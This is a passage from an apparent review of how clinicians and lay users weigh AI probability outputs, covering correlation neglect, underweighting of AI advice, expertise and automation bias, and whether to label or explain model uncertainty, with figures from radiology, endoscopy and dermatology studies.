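If the clinician and the AI both reacted to the same shadow on the X-ray, multiplying the two ratios counts that shadow twice. Economists call this correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes it as mistaking agreement between two sources for independent corroboration.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, work out the correction. They treat evidence as a collection of separate clues and define the overlap as the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. If the human and the AI are equally accurate, the user should raise each likelihood ratio to the power 1 ÷ (1 + overlap) before multiplying. With no overlap, the power is 1 and the answer is still 85%. If the clinician already has half of the AI's clues, the power is two thirds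 and the answer falls to 61%. As the overlap approaches 100%, the power approaches one half, which means taking the square root of each ratio:

0.111 × 1.96 × 3.67 = 0.80

That is a probability of about 44%, so the clinician should no longer treat. The simple average of 45% is almost the same, so averaging is a reasonable habit when two readers have seen the same film, though it works poorly when they have seen different things.

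### Why expertise changes the right answer

Three clinicians could start from the same 30% estimate, see the same 60% from the AI, and be right to reach different conclusions. A specialist who has already considered everything the AI uses, and more, learns nothing from it and should stay at 30%. A novice who noticed only some of what the AI picked up, and nothing else, should move to 60%. A physician who hasn't seen the X-ray may have based the 30% on the patient's history and blood tests, and if this evidence is independent of the AI's, should go to 85%.

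Kong and colleagues also show why overlap tends to grow with expertise. If the AI picks up a random selection of the available clues, a person who knows a given share of all the clues will, on average, know the same share of the AI's. A radiologist who recognises 80% of the useful signs in an X-ray should therefore expect 80% of the AI's evidence to be familiar, while a trainee who recognises 20% should expect most of it to be new.

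An accurate user should also change fewer decisions even when the AI's evidence is entirely new, because accurate and well-calibrated users more often start with estimates close to 0% or 100%. The likelihood ratio of 13.5 raises a clinician's estimate from 30% to 85%, but it raises an estimate of 2% only to 22%.

Information the AI lacks can also cancel its evidence. If last year's X-ray shows the same shadow, the radiologist knows it is an old scar and should hardly respond to the AI's 60%. So the weight that even one expert should give the AI varies from patient to patient. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people instead average their own prediction with the algorithm's using the same weight every time, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks.

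### Giving the AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far specialists depart from the ideal. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients, some alone, some with the AI's probabilities, some with the patient's clinical history and some with both. For each possible finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Most of these findings have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

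Measuring how the AI changed a radiologist's judgement required readings of the same X-ray by the same radiologist with and without it. Thirty-three radiologists read X-rays from 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. Another 35 read X-rays from 50 patients, first without the AI and then with it.

The AI ranked patients more accurately than 78% of the radiologists did. When radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, they moved their own about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average became no more accurate. The clinical history, however, brought their probabilities 4% closer to the experts' verdicts.

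Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a version of Bayes' rule with two adjustable powers:

final odds = (radiologist's own odds)ᵈ × (AI's likelihood ratio)ᵇ

For an ideal user, both powers are 1. The radiologists' powers were 0.88 for their own odds and 0.26 for the AI's evidence. In the worked example, raising the AI's ratio of 13.5 to the power 0.26 reduces it to 1.97. A clinician who behaved like the average radiologist would therefore move from 30% to 48%, just below the treatment threshold.

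The 0.26 is less certain than it looks. After the researchers corrected the radiologists' stated probabilities for miscalibration, the estimated powers were 0.64 for the radiologists' own odds and 0.60 for the AI's evidence, meaning they weighted the two almost equally. The AI's superiority also depends on the standard used to judge accuracy. When that standard was the average opinion of the other radiologists in the experiment, who had the clinical history, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists.

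But other studies have found that people give AI too little weight. Kong and colleagues analysed data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help, and estimated that they gave its information about 29% of the ideal weight. Participants' accuracy still rose by 21 percentage points. Giving the chatbot's information the ideal weight would have added another 2.6 points with the stronger of two chatbots and almost nothing with the weaker one, so underweighting lowers accuracy most when the AI is good.

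Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, compared professionals with lay people. They asked 70 people who worked in US national security and 301 online participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph and to give probabilities for three events, such as whether the United Kingdom would formally start leaving the European Union by July 2017. Everyone then saw the same advice and answered again, but some participants read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from people.

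Lay people moved further toward the advice when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave little weight to advice from either source, less than the roughly 30% typical in such experiments. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as human, but the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's when it was labelled as algorithmic.

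A skilled forecaster should give advice less weight, so the discounting alone doesn't prove a mistake. The difference in accuracy is better evidence, but it rests on only three forecasts, and in one of those the advice gave only a 12% chance to an event that happened. The groups also differed in age and sex, as the professionals were older on average and 67 of the 70 were men. The advice included no statement of its reliability, so the experiment can't show how professionals respond to an AI that reports its uncertainty.

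People may give AI too little weight partly because they overrate their own judgement, rather than because they distrust AI. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of participants chose to be paid according to an algorithm's estimate rather than another person's, but only 66% chose it over their own. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) similarly found that people in a fact-checking experiment responded too little to AI mainly because they were overconfident about their own information.

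Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, found a related pattern among the 227 radiologists, this time using 15 findings and scoring each answer as right or wrong. Accuracy rose only from 90.1% to 90.6% with the AI. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in that match. Less accurate radiologists also gained more than others whose confidence was equally well matched. These associations don't prove that teaching radiologists about their own error rates would help, but they make it worth trying.

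Specialists may also give AI more weight as they get used to it. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced software that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but 12% by the second year. We can't tell from the rejection rate alone whether they had learned how good the software was or had stopped checking it as carefully.

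### Counting the same evidence twice

Underweighting alone can't explain why the AI failed to help the radiologists. Someone who adjusts their estimate in the right direction but too little should still do at least as well as without the AI, because any decision changed by a small adjustment would also be changed by the full one. Yet Agarwal and colleagues found that the AI made radiologists less accurate when its output was in the uncertain range of roughly 20% to 60%. It made them more accurate when it predicted with confidence that a finding was absent, and the two effects cancelled out. The AI also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was there.

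The researchers attribute this to radiologists treating the AI's reading as independent of their own, although both came from the same image. This can move a user's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a radiologist sees a fairly clear shadow and puts the probability of pneumonia at 70%, and the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is three times the base rate, it looks like further evidence for pneumonia when taken alone, and multiplying the ratios raises the radiologist's estimate to 90%. But if a shadow that clear were pneumonia, the AI would usually give a high probability. Suppose that, among patients this radiologist puts at 70%, the AI gives about 30% to one in ten of those with pneumonia and to one in four of those without it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.4, and the correct probability is 48%. With the powers of 0.88 and 0.26, the average radiologist's estimate would rise to 75%.

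Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by how ignoring the overlap would change them. They measured error as the difference between the probability a radiologist gave and the experts' verdict.

| If the radiologist ignores the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error when the AI was shown |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Right direction, possibly too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
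| Wrong direction | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

Neglect of shared evidence predicts this pattern. A model in which radiologists ignored the overlap also fitted their answers much better than models in which they allowed for it. The researchers did not preregister that comparison, and it relies on their estimate of what each radiologist should have concluded. The finding that middling outputs did harm doesn't depend on the model, because it comes directly from comparing readings with and without the AI.

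The radiologists had seen 50 example X-rays with the AI's output and, before starting, had to correctly answer a question about whether the AI used the clinical history. But a radiologist can know that the AI sees only the X-ray without knowing how much of its evidence they already have. A hospital that wants to reduce double counting could have clinicians record what they saw in the image separately from what they know about the patient, though none of these experiments tested that.

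Underweighting and double counting partly offset each other. If the overlap in the worked example is nearly complete, the right answer is 44%, close to the average radiologist's 48%. Kong and colleagues also conclude from theory that trusting the AI somewhat too little can protect a user who counts shared evidence twice. Training that only encourages clinicians to trust the AI more could therefore make them less accurate.

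### Telling good advice from bad

Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, reported a more encouraging result. They tested 21 endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Ten were experts with at least five years of experience, and 11 were non-experts who had each done fewer than 500 colonoscopies. Each doctor watched 504 videos of bowel growths and judged whether each growth was an adenoma, a type that can become cancerous. At least two weeks later, they judged the same videos again with an AI's diagnosis on the screen. The correct diagnoses came from laboratory analysis of the tissue.

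The AI displayed no confidence score, but its label could change from frame to frame, between "adenoma", "non-adenoma" and messages that it had no prediction or was still analysing. The doctors rated how confident the AI seemed, apparently judging it as they would a hesitant colleague. The AI was right 67% of the time when they rated its confidence very low and 91% when they rated it very high.

Their decisions followed these ratings closely. When their first diagnosis had differed from the AI's, they switched to the AI's this often:

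| Confidence | Switched, by the AI's apparent confidence | Switched, by the doctor's own first confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 28% | 70% |
| Low | 44% | 74% |
| High | 83% | 67% |
| Very high | 89% | 60% |

Reverberi and colleagues describe this as roughly Bayesian, because the doctors weighed both sources by their reliability. But the AI's apparent confidence mattered far more than the doctors' own, and even doctors who had been very confident switched 60% of the time. The effect of the AI's apparent confidence may be smaller than it looks, because the doctors rated that confidence in the same session as they gave their final answer, and those who had decided to agree with the AI may have remembered it as more confident.

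Doctors' accuracy rose from 77% to 80% with the AI. The paper concludes that doctors and AI together outperformed either alone, but that depends on how the AI's unclear outputs are scored. The AI was right 73% of the time if they count as errors and 85% if they are left out.

Experts and non-experts responded differently. Each figure below is the odds of the outcome with the AI divided by the odds without it, so 1 means no change.

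| Outcome | Experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing with the AI | 2.88 | 3.20 |
| Correct diagnosis, all cases | 1.15 | 1.61 |
| Correct diagnosis when the AI was right | 3.22 | 3.65 |
| Correct diagnosis when the AI was wrong | 0.45 | 0.63 |

Non-experts gained more overall, as expected given that they had more to learn. Surprisingly, experts were worse at telling good advice from bad. They benefited slightly less from correct advice and lost more from wrong advice. Using the ratios in the last row, a doctor who would be right unaided on 75% of such cases would fall to 57% with the experts' ratio and to 65% with the non-experts'. The difference between the groups is fairly clear statistically for wrong advice but could easily be chance for correct advice.

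Experts were more willing than non-experts to accept a wrong "adenoma" label from the AI. Reverberi and colleagues suggest that experts may have accepted these false alarms because they were keener to avoid missing a real adenoma. This explanation fits the finding that the AI helped experts catch more adenomas but did not make them better at recognising harmless growths, whereas non-experts improved at both. Differences in confidence don't explain the result, because both groups trusted the AI slightly more than themselves.

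If this explanation is right, the experts had a lower threshold for action, which looks like poor judgment when every wrong diagnosis counts equally. Experts should also resist a wrong "non-adenoma" label at least as well as non-experts do. The figures fit that prediction, but the explanation is plausible, not established, because the study included only ten experts and did not test their thresholds directly.

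### Confident, middling and very uncertain outputs

The radiologists' weights give rough predictions for other outputs. The table keeps the clinician's estimate at 30% and the base rate at 10%. The overlap column assumes the clinician and the AI are equally accurate and share nearly all their evidence.

| AI output | Ideal answer, independent evidence | Ideal answer, nearly complete overlap | Predicted answer, from Agarwal and colleagues' weights |
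|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 11% | 10% | 25% |
| 30% | 62% | 30% | 40% |
| 50% | 79% | 40% | 46% |
| 80% | 94% | 57% | 55% |
| 95% | 99% | 74% | 64% |

When the output is confident, such as 3% or 95%, the clinician adjusts their estimate too little, whichever column is right. Showing the output should still help, because the adjustment is in the right direction. Lay users and non-specialists will probably follow it more readily than specialists and, if the AI is right, gain more from it. The evidence is better for confident "absent" outputs than for confident "present" ones, because Agarwal and colleagues had few cases above 80%.

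A middling output such as 80% will probably move most users toward the AI's answer, though not always far enough to change their decision. Whether a small shift is a mistake depends mainly on how much the user's information overlaps with the AI's. A physician who has examined the patient but not read the X-ray should end near 94% and will probably stop well short. A radiologist who has read the same X-ray as the AI may land close to the right answer by accident. Agarwal and colleagues saw some improvement for outputs between 60% and 80%, but had too few cases to be sure of it.

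Responses to very uncertain outputs, around 30% to 50%, are the hardest to predict because the two medical studies had different results. The endoscopists mostly ignored an AI that seemed very unsure, while the radiologists moved their estimates toward middling percentages and became less accurate. The display may explain the difference, since a label that flickers between two diagnoses makes the AI look unsure, while "40%" beside a rare finding can look like a warning that the finding is there. Developers should therefore test very uncertain outputs separately, with specialists who have already seen the same evidence as the AI, because an average over all outputs can hide the harm.

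## Finding out who follows wrong advice and who rejects right advice

An average over all users can also hide harm. A hospital's overall accuracy may stay the same after it adopts an AI system even though its trainees follow wrong advice and its specialists ignore right advice. People often expect novices to rely on AI too much and experts too little. Good experiments support each half of this expectation, but others contradict it, and hardly any tested how people respond to an AI's stated uncertainty.

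### What 45 studies of clinicians found

Expertise was the factor that researchers examined most often in the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed. It featured in 34 of them, with these results:

| Comparison of experts with non-experts | Result | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in performance from AI | Similar | 9 |
| Gain in performance from AI | Larger for non-experts | 6 |
| Gain in performance from AI | Larger for experts | 2 |
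| Attitude to the AI | Experts less favourable | 4 |
| Attitude to the AI | No relationship | 1 |
| Agreement with the AI | Experts agreed less | 5 |
| Agreement with the AI | No clear relationship | 5 |

The review's discussion gives 16 as the total for performance, but the counts add up to 17.

The nine "similar" results are weaker evidence of equality than they look. In at least two of them, the AI did not improve performance overall, so there was little gain to compare between the groups. Small samples can also miss real differences. The median study in the review had 86 participants, and if half were experts, it would detect a difference of half a standard deviation only about 63% of the time.

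The results on agreement are also hard to interpret because agreeing less with an AI is an improvement only when its advice is wrong, and just 13 of the 45 studies reported results separately for right and wrong advice. Two studies found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong advice.

Only two of the 45 studies tested the effect of showing clinicians how certain the AI is. One was the experiment with randomly generated percentages on heart tracings, whose counts contradict its headline result. The other was a 2024 chest X-ray trial by Prinster and colleagues, which mainly compared types of explanation. Other studies displayed probabilities but did not test whether this made a difference. Most of what researchers know about expertise therefore concerns reactions to advice, and applying it to reactions to uncertainty takes some guesswork. Specialists who ignore all advice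 will presumably ignore a percentage too, but it is unclear whether seeing "55%" would make trainees who follow all advice more careful.

### Who follows wrong advice

In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026), 20 radiology residents read written reports of 15 fictional breast cases. Ten residents were in their first three years of training, and the other ten were in their fourth or fifth year and had completed a breast imaging rotation. Each report included the AI's estimate of cancer risk as a percentage, with a sentence interpreting it. Half of the estimates the residents saw were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

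The residents chose what to do next, such as a biopsy or a routine scan a year later. The table shows how often they chose correctly:

| Residents and cases | With a right estimate | With a wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| Advanced, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Early-stage, cancers only | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced, cancers only | 88% | 96% |

When given wrong estimates, advanced residents chose the wrong management in 8 of 75 cases and early-stage residents in 41 of 75, so the advanced residents erred about a fifth as often. The odds ratio for following a wrong estimate, 0.09 for advanced compared with early-stage residents, makes the difference sound more extreme. With only 20 residents, its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.03 to 0.30.

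Early-stage residents did notice that something was off when the AI's estimate was wrong. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median confidence was 3 for wrong estimates and 4 for right ones, compared with 1 and 5 for advanced residents. But even when residents put the findings in the correct category despite a wrong estimate, they chose the management that fitted the wrong estimate 19% of the time.

The experiment had no condition without AI, so it can't show how much of the early-stage residents' drop from 77% to 45% came from wrong estimates hurting and how much from right estimates helping. The residents also saw the percentage and its interpretation together, and might have been more sceptical of the percentage alone.

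Seniority protected much less against wrong advice in an older experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
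| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The three groups barely differed when the AI's suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its staff only on those cases would conclude that experience made no difference.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying these percentages to practice because the AI was simulated. The AI was also wrong in 30% of its later suggestions. But the advanced breast residents faced even more errors and lost almost no accuracy. Perhaps they became suspicious because the AI was off by 33 points or more in half of all cases, while the mammography readers had come to trust it after ten right suggestions in a row. The tasks also differed, so this is only one possible explanation.

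Experience also affected how readers responded to false alarms on brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries). When the AI had marked a harmless feature, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without the AI. With the AI, the count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

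Evidence on lay people's financial decisions is more limited. Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, asked 240 people to rank three stocks, discuss them with a chatbot and rank them again. The researchers assigned the chatbot a ranking to argue for, regardless of the participant's own view. In an exploratory analysis, people who rated their own investment expertise lower appeared to be more easily swayed. Because the stocks had no objectively correct order, the study can't show whether these people also made more mistakes.

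### Who rejects right advice

The clearest evidence of underreliance comes from specialists. Küper and colleagues asked 223 dermatologists in Germany to rate 24 photographs of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating and could revise their own. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate. Their first answers were right 64% of the time.

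In 1,384 cases a dermatologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, and the dermatologist switched to the right answer in 139, or 10%. In another 569 cases the dermatologist was right at first and the AI was wrong, and the dermatologist kept the right answer in 487, or 86%. Overall accuracy rose by one percentage point, to 65%, compared with the 79% that copying the AI every time would have produced.

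Dermatologists kept a right answer in 86% of the cases where the AI contradicted it, so they gave one up in the other 14%. They accepted a correction less often, in 10% of the cases where the AI offered one. Dividing the 10% by the 14% gives a ratio of 0.7, which is lower than the ratio of 1 expected from someone who can't tell good advice from bad.

The scoring explains part of this. Küper and colleagues counted any answer between 41 and 60 as wrong, and dermatologists moved on average about a tenth of the way toward the AI's answer. Suppose a lesion is malignant and the AI wrongly puts it at 20. A dermatologist who starts at 64 and moves a tenth of the way ends just below 60, so a right answer becomes a wrong one. If the AI correctly puts the lesion at 80, a dermatologist who starts at 30 ends at 35 and is still wrong. Dermatologists relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice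 as measured by weight of advice, though both averages round to 0.1.

The display gave them little help in choosing. The AI's slider always sat at a random position 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so the AI always looked fairly sure, and small differences in its apparent confidence meant nothing.

More experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less and moved less toward its advice, but the effect was small. Through lower trust, each year of experience reduced the weight of advice by about 0.001, or 0.02 over 20 years. Liking technology or feeling in control of it made no detectable difference. Dermatologists who generally trusted technology rejected right advice less often but also followed wrong advice more often.

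Outside medicine, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found the same imbalance among expert quiz players working with AI. They missed useful help in 3.9% of opportunities and let the AI mislead them in 1.7%.

But less experienced people can underrely on AI too. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested medical students and primary care physicians on ear infections, with an AI that was right 86% of the time. The students were the most likely both to follow wrong advice and to reject right advice, followed by the least experienced physicians. The most experienced physicians reached the highest accuracy with the AI. This makes sense if people need some knowledge of the subject to recognise good corrections as well as bad ones. A trainee who resists the AI is therefore not necessarily exercising judgement.

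### When experience predicts little

Among specialists, further experience may not predict much. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analysed 140 radiologists from the chest X-ray experiment in which radiologists gave the AI too little weight. Errors are again the distance from the expert verdict, in percentage points.

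After correction for noise, the AI reduced average error by 0.47 points in the half of radiologists who gained most and increased it by 0.36 points in the other half. But years of experience, a specialty in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would gain. When Yu and colleagues combined all three in one model, the radiologists predicted to gain less improved by 0.09 points and those predicted to gain more improved by 0.07.

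Unaided skill was not a reliable predictor either, although a careless analysis makes it look like one by mistaking chance for an effect of the AI. Suppose that an AI has no effect and that a radiologist's error on any case is either 10 or 30 points, with equal chance, so the average is 20. If the unaided reading was off by 30, the reading with AI will be off by 20 on average, and the AI will seem to have reduced the error by 10 points. If the unaided reading was off by only 10, the AI will seem to have increased the error by 10 points.

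This is regression to the mean. Yu and colleagues avoided it by measuring skill on one set of patients and the effect of AI on another. When they used the same patients for both, a strong but false link between the two appeared. Other findings that an AI helps the weakest users most may be distorted in the same way if the researchers didn't use separate cases. The problem doesn't affect comparisons by rank or years of training, such as those in the breast imaging studies.

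The size of the AI's errors was a better predictor. Radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points when the AI's probability was within 20 points of the expert verdict, and rose by about 17 points when it was off by more than 80. Overestimates also did more harm than underestimates of the same size.

Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) found similarly mixed results in *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*. In the study, 22 endoscopists looked for early cancer and precancerous changes in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that alters the lining of the gullet. Wrong advice misled non-experts in 15 of the 52 cases where they had been right at first (29%), and experts in 5 of 18 (28%). Right advice corrected non-experts in 70 of 183 cases (38%) and experts in 16 of 57 (28%).

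The non-experts' higher rate of correction fits the idea that experts underrely on AI, but a gap of that size could easily be due to chance, and the study had only four experts. The paper also reports that experts were more likely to abandon a right diagnosis that the AI agreed with, but there were only 11 such changes in total. Those 11 were 9% of the 122 diagnoses that changed, though the abstract mistakenly describes them as 9% of initially correct diagnoses. They were under 2% of the cases in which the endoscopist's first diagnosis and the AI's were both right.

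The AI highlighted suspicious areas with a heat map, which sometimes flickered, a visible sign of uncertainty. The flickering was present but didn't prevent the mistake in 46% of the cases where wrong advice misled an endoscopist.

Seniority may matter much more in some experiments than in others because researchers produce the AI's errors in different ways. In both breast imaging studies the researchers invented the errors, so a wrong suggestion could appear on a case that an experienced reader found easy. In the chest X-ray and Barrett's studies the AI made its own mistakes, and an AI often fails on the images that people find difficult. Roser and colleagues found ten videos that more than half of the endoscopists got wrong, and the missed cancers among them often had an unstable heat map. Experts have less of an advantage on such cases. This would also fit the earlier result that expert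 endoscopists judging bowel growths lost more from wrong advice than non-experts did. No study has directly compared invented errors with real ones, but a hospital should be wary of relying on seniority as a safeguard if the evidence comes only from invented errors.

Senior clinicians can also benefit from AI. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, a study of collapsed lungs, emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases. However, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, which pooled earlier studies, found that junior clinicians using AI still performed worse than senior clinicians using it, after adjusting for the type of scan.

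### First impressions

Two equally expert users can also form different opinions of the same system because they saw its successes and failures in a different order. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) tested this in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* with a simulated AI that named insects and spiders in photographs. Of the 111 participants they analysed, 55 had taken at least a year of university courses in entomology or worked in a related field. The others were students with little or no knowledge of insects.

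Everyone saw the same 40 photographs, of which the AI labelled 19 correctly and 21 incorrectly. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the other half saw all the errors first. Everyone rated their trust from 1 to 7 after every five photographs.

Whether the AI's errors came early or late made no reliable difference to novices, because they could not recognise most of the errors. They trusted the AI throughout and overestimated its accuracy. Experienced participants who saw correct labels first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared. Those who saw the errors first began with low trust, which barely recovered when the AI began to get everything right. Eleven of these 27 participants said they had distrusted it all along. One noticed the improvement but still would not trust the AI because "the misidentifications it made were too scandalous".

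Low trust was reasonable for an AI that was wrong more than half the time. But experienced people reached different conclusions about it from the same evidence, which is worrying because the same thing could happen with a good system. If an AI is right 90% of the time and its errors fall at random, about 8% of new users will see at least two errors in their first five cases. In a department of 50 specialists, that is about four people who may dismiss the system in the first week.

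Nourani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, starting users with a mix of right and wrong examples so that first impressions don't depend on luck. Novices would also need someone to point out the errors and explain them. The experiment measured stated trust, not whether people followed the AI, and the labels came without confidence scores. An early error shown with 55% confidence might damage an expert's trust less than one shown with 95%, but nobody has checked this.

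### Whether experts are right to trust AI less

Jackson and colleagues suggest that clinicians' trust may be "naturally appropriate" at the group level. Experienced clinicians usually perform better, have less to gain from AI and trust it less. The review adds that trust may still be inappropriate in individual decisions, because clinicians often can't tell right recommendations from wrong ones.

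The claim about groups holds only if the more senior group is also more skilled. This was true of the breast imaging residents, whose advanced group was more accurate even when the AI was right. But dermatologists with up to five years of experience were right 63.5% of the time unaided, barely less than the 64.1% for those with more experience. The AI was right 79% of the time, so it could have helped both groups about equally, and greater skill did not justify the experienced dermatologists' extra distrust. Yu and colleagues also found that experience did not predict who would benefit from AI.

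Grouping people by expertise also hides disagreement within groups. In *Trust in Prediction Models*, Ooge and Verbert (2021) interviewed four people with similar expertise in predictive modelling about the same price forecasts. Two trusted the model and two did not.

The claim about individual decisions has better support. The table sets the endoscopists' ratios beside the dermatologists' 0.7.

| Group | Switched to right advice | Gave up a right answer | Ratio |
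|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists (Küper and colleagues) | 10% | 14% | 0.7 |
| Barrett's experts (Roser and colleagues) | 28% | 28% | 1.0 |
| Barrett's non-experts (Roser and colleagues) | 38% | 29% | 1.3 |

None of these ratios is far above 1, and neither specialist group's ratio is above 1 at all. The figure for Barrett's experts depends on only 18 cases of wrong advice, and the dermatologists' figure depends on an unusual scoring rule, but together they give no sign that specialists are more cautious about wrong advice than right advice. The advanced breast residents were an exception. They gave right estimates the highest confidence rating and wrong ones the lowest, but their AI's errors were large enough for a trained reader to spot.

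### What to measure in each group

A hospital introducing such a system should measure, for each group of users, how often they switch to right advice and how often they give up right answers. It also needs to know how many chances each group has to do either. Take an AI that is right 85% of the time and suppose, for simplicity, that its errors are unrelated to the users' errors. The specialists in this invented hospital are right 95% of the time unaided and the trainees 65%. If they switch at the rates of the Barrett's experts and non-experts, this happens in every 1,000 cases:

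| | Specialists | Trainees |
|---|---|---|
| User wrong, AI right | 42 | 298 |
| Errors corrected | 12 | 113 |
| User right, AI wrong | 142 | 98 |
| Errors introduced | 40 | 28 |
| Net change in right answers | −28 | +85 |

The two groups give up right answers at almost the same rate, yet the AI harms the specialists and helps the trainees. Jackson and colleagues quote a 2020 study of skin cancer diagnosis by Tschandl and colleagues, who concluded that experts with high confidence in their first diagnosis should ignore AI support. That advice suits these invented specialists but would have been bad for the dermatologists, whose AI was much more accurate than they were.

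The hospital should then calculate both rates separately for outputs the AI presents as confident and those it presents as uncertain, which few researchers have done. If trainees follow wrong advice as often when the AI reports 60% confidence as when it reports 95%, they are not using the percentage. The same is true of specialists who reject right advice equally often at both levels, and a clearer display may not help them until they have seen evidence that the AI's confident outputs deserve more weight.

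The priorities differ by group:

| Group | Mistake to look for first | What else to record |
|---|---|---|
| Task experts | Keeping a wrong answer against confident, right advice | Unaided accuracy and the AI's accuracy on the same cases; errors seen in the first weeks |
| Non-specialist professionals | Either mistake | Whether they had information that the AI lacked |
| Trainees | Giving up a right answer when a miss would be dangerous | The treatment they chose as well as the diagnosis |
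| Lay users | Following advice they cannot check | How far their choice moved, including when no answer is objectively right |

A trust questionnaire can't replace counting how often people follow wrong advice and reject right advice. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, participants reported less trust in the AI's wrong recommendations than in its right ones but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Rahman and colleagues found that tailoring a chatbot's arguments to a person's circumstances raised the share who reconsidered their ranking from 35% to 59% but did not detectably change how much people trusted the chatbot. Users' confidence in their own answers can't replace these counts either. Clinicians in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* were right 62.5%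 of the time when the AI was right and 40% when it was wrong, but their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy.

Group results may still be too coarse for deciding who should have the AI. None of the traits Yu and colleagues examined predicted who would benefit, so they recommend measuring each radiologist's response on cases that resemble the hospital's patients. A radiologist will disagree with the AI only a few times in a short test, so a hospital would need many cases per person, or several months of records, before treating two radiologists differently.

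## Deciding whether to explain why the model is unsure

Many users want reasons as well as a number, as most of the hospital staff in Rollwagen and colleagues' study did. Alongside "72% probability of pneumonia", a developer can name the source of the uncertainty, such as "the model was trained on few X-rays of children". The developer can also show the evidence behind the output by drawing a box around the shadow that raised the probability.

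Naming the source of the uncertainty helps a user decide what to do about it. If the image is blurred, someone can repeat the X-ray. If the model was trained on few X-rays of children, a paediatric radiologist can take over. Showing the evidence helps a user check the output, but only if they know what to look for. A radiologist may see at once that the box marked on the X-ray surrounds an old scar, but a patient can't tell and may find the box convincing simply because it is there.

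### Labelling uncertainty as aleatoric or epistemic

Holstein and colleagues tested whether people respond differently to aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability in the cases, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned. They ran two experiments on house prices, each with 80 lay participants who lived in the US and were recruited online. The researchers chose a task that needs no expert knowledge and did not measure whether any participants knew the housing market.

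In the first experiment, participants guessed the prices of 12 houses, saw a range from a simulated AI and guessed again. The narrowest range extended 3% either side of the AI's estimate, and the widest extended 90%. Half the participants learned that the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric) and half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). Everyone had to pass a test on what their term meant.

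People relied on the AI less as the range widened, and the label itself made almost no difference (p = 0.95). The decline may have been steeper under the "knowledge" label. The paper's conclusion presents this as a finding, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.08).

Participants who ignored the label were right to do so. The researchers set the AI's error at three quarters of the stated uncertainty, so an estimate marked 40% uncertain missed the true price by about 30%, whichever label it had. The label therefore added nothing useful to the width of the range. Participants also had no way to act on the label, such as calling a surveyor when the model had seen few similar houses. Labels might still help where they change what a person does next.

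People in the experiment also moved much less toward the AI's estimate when their first guess already fell inside its range. This is a problem when the range is wide, because it contains more first guesses and a very unsure AI can appear to agree with almost everyone.

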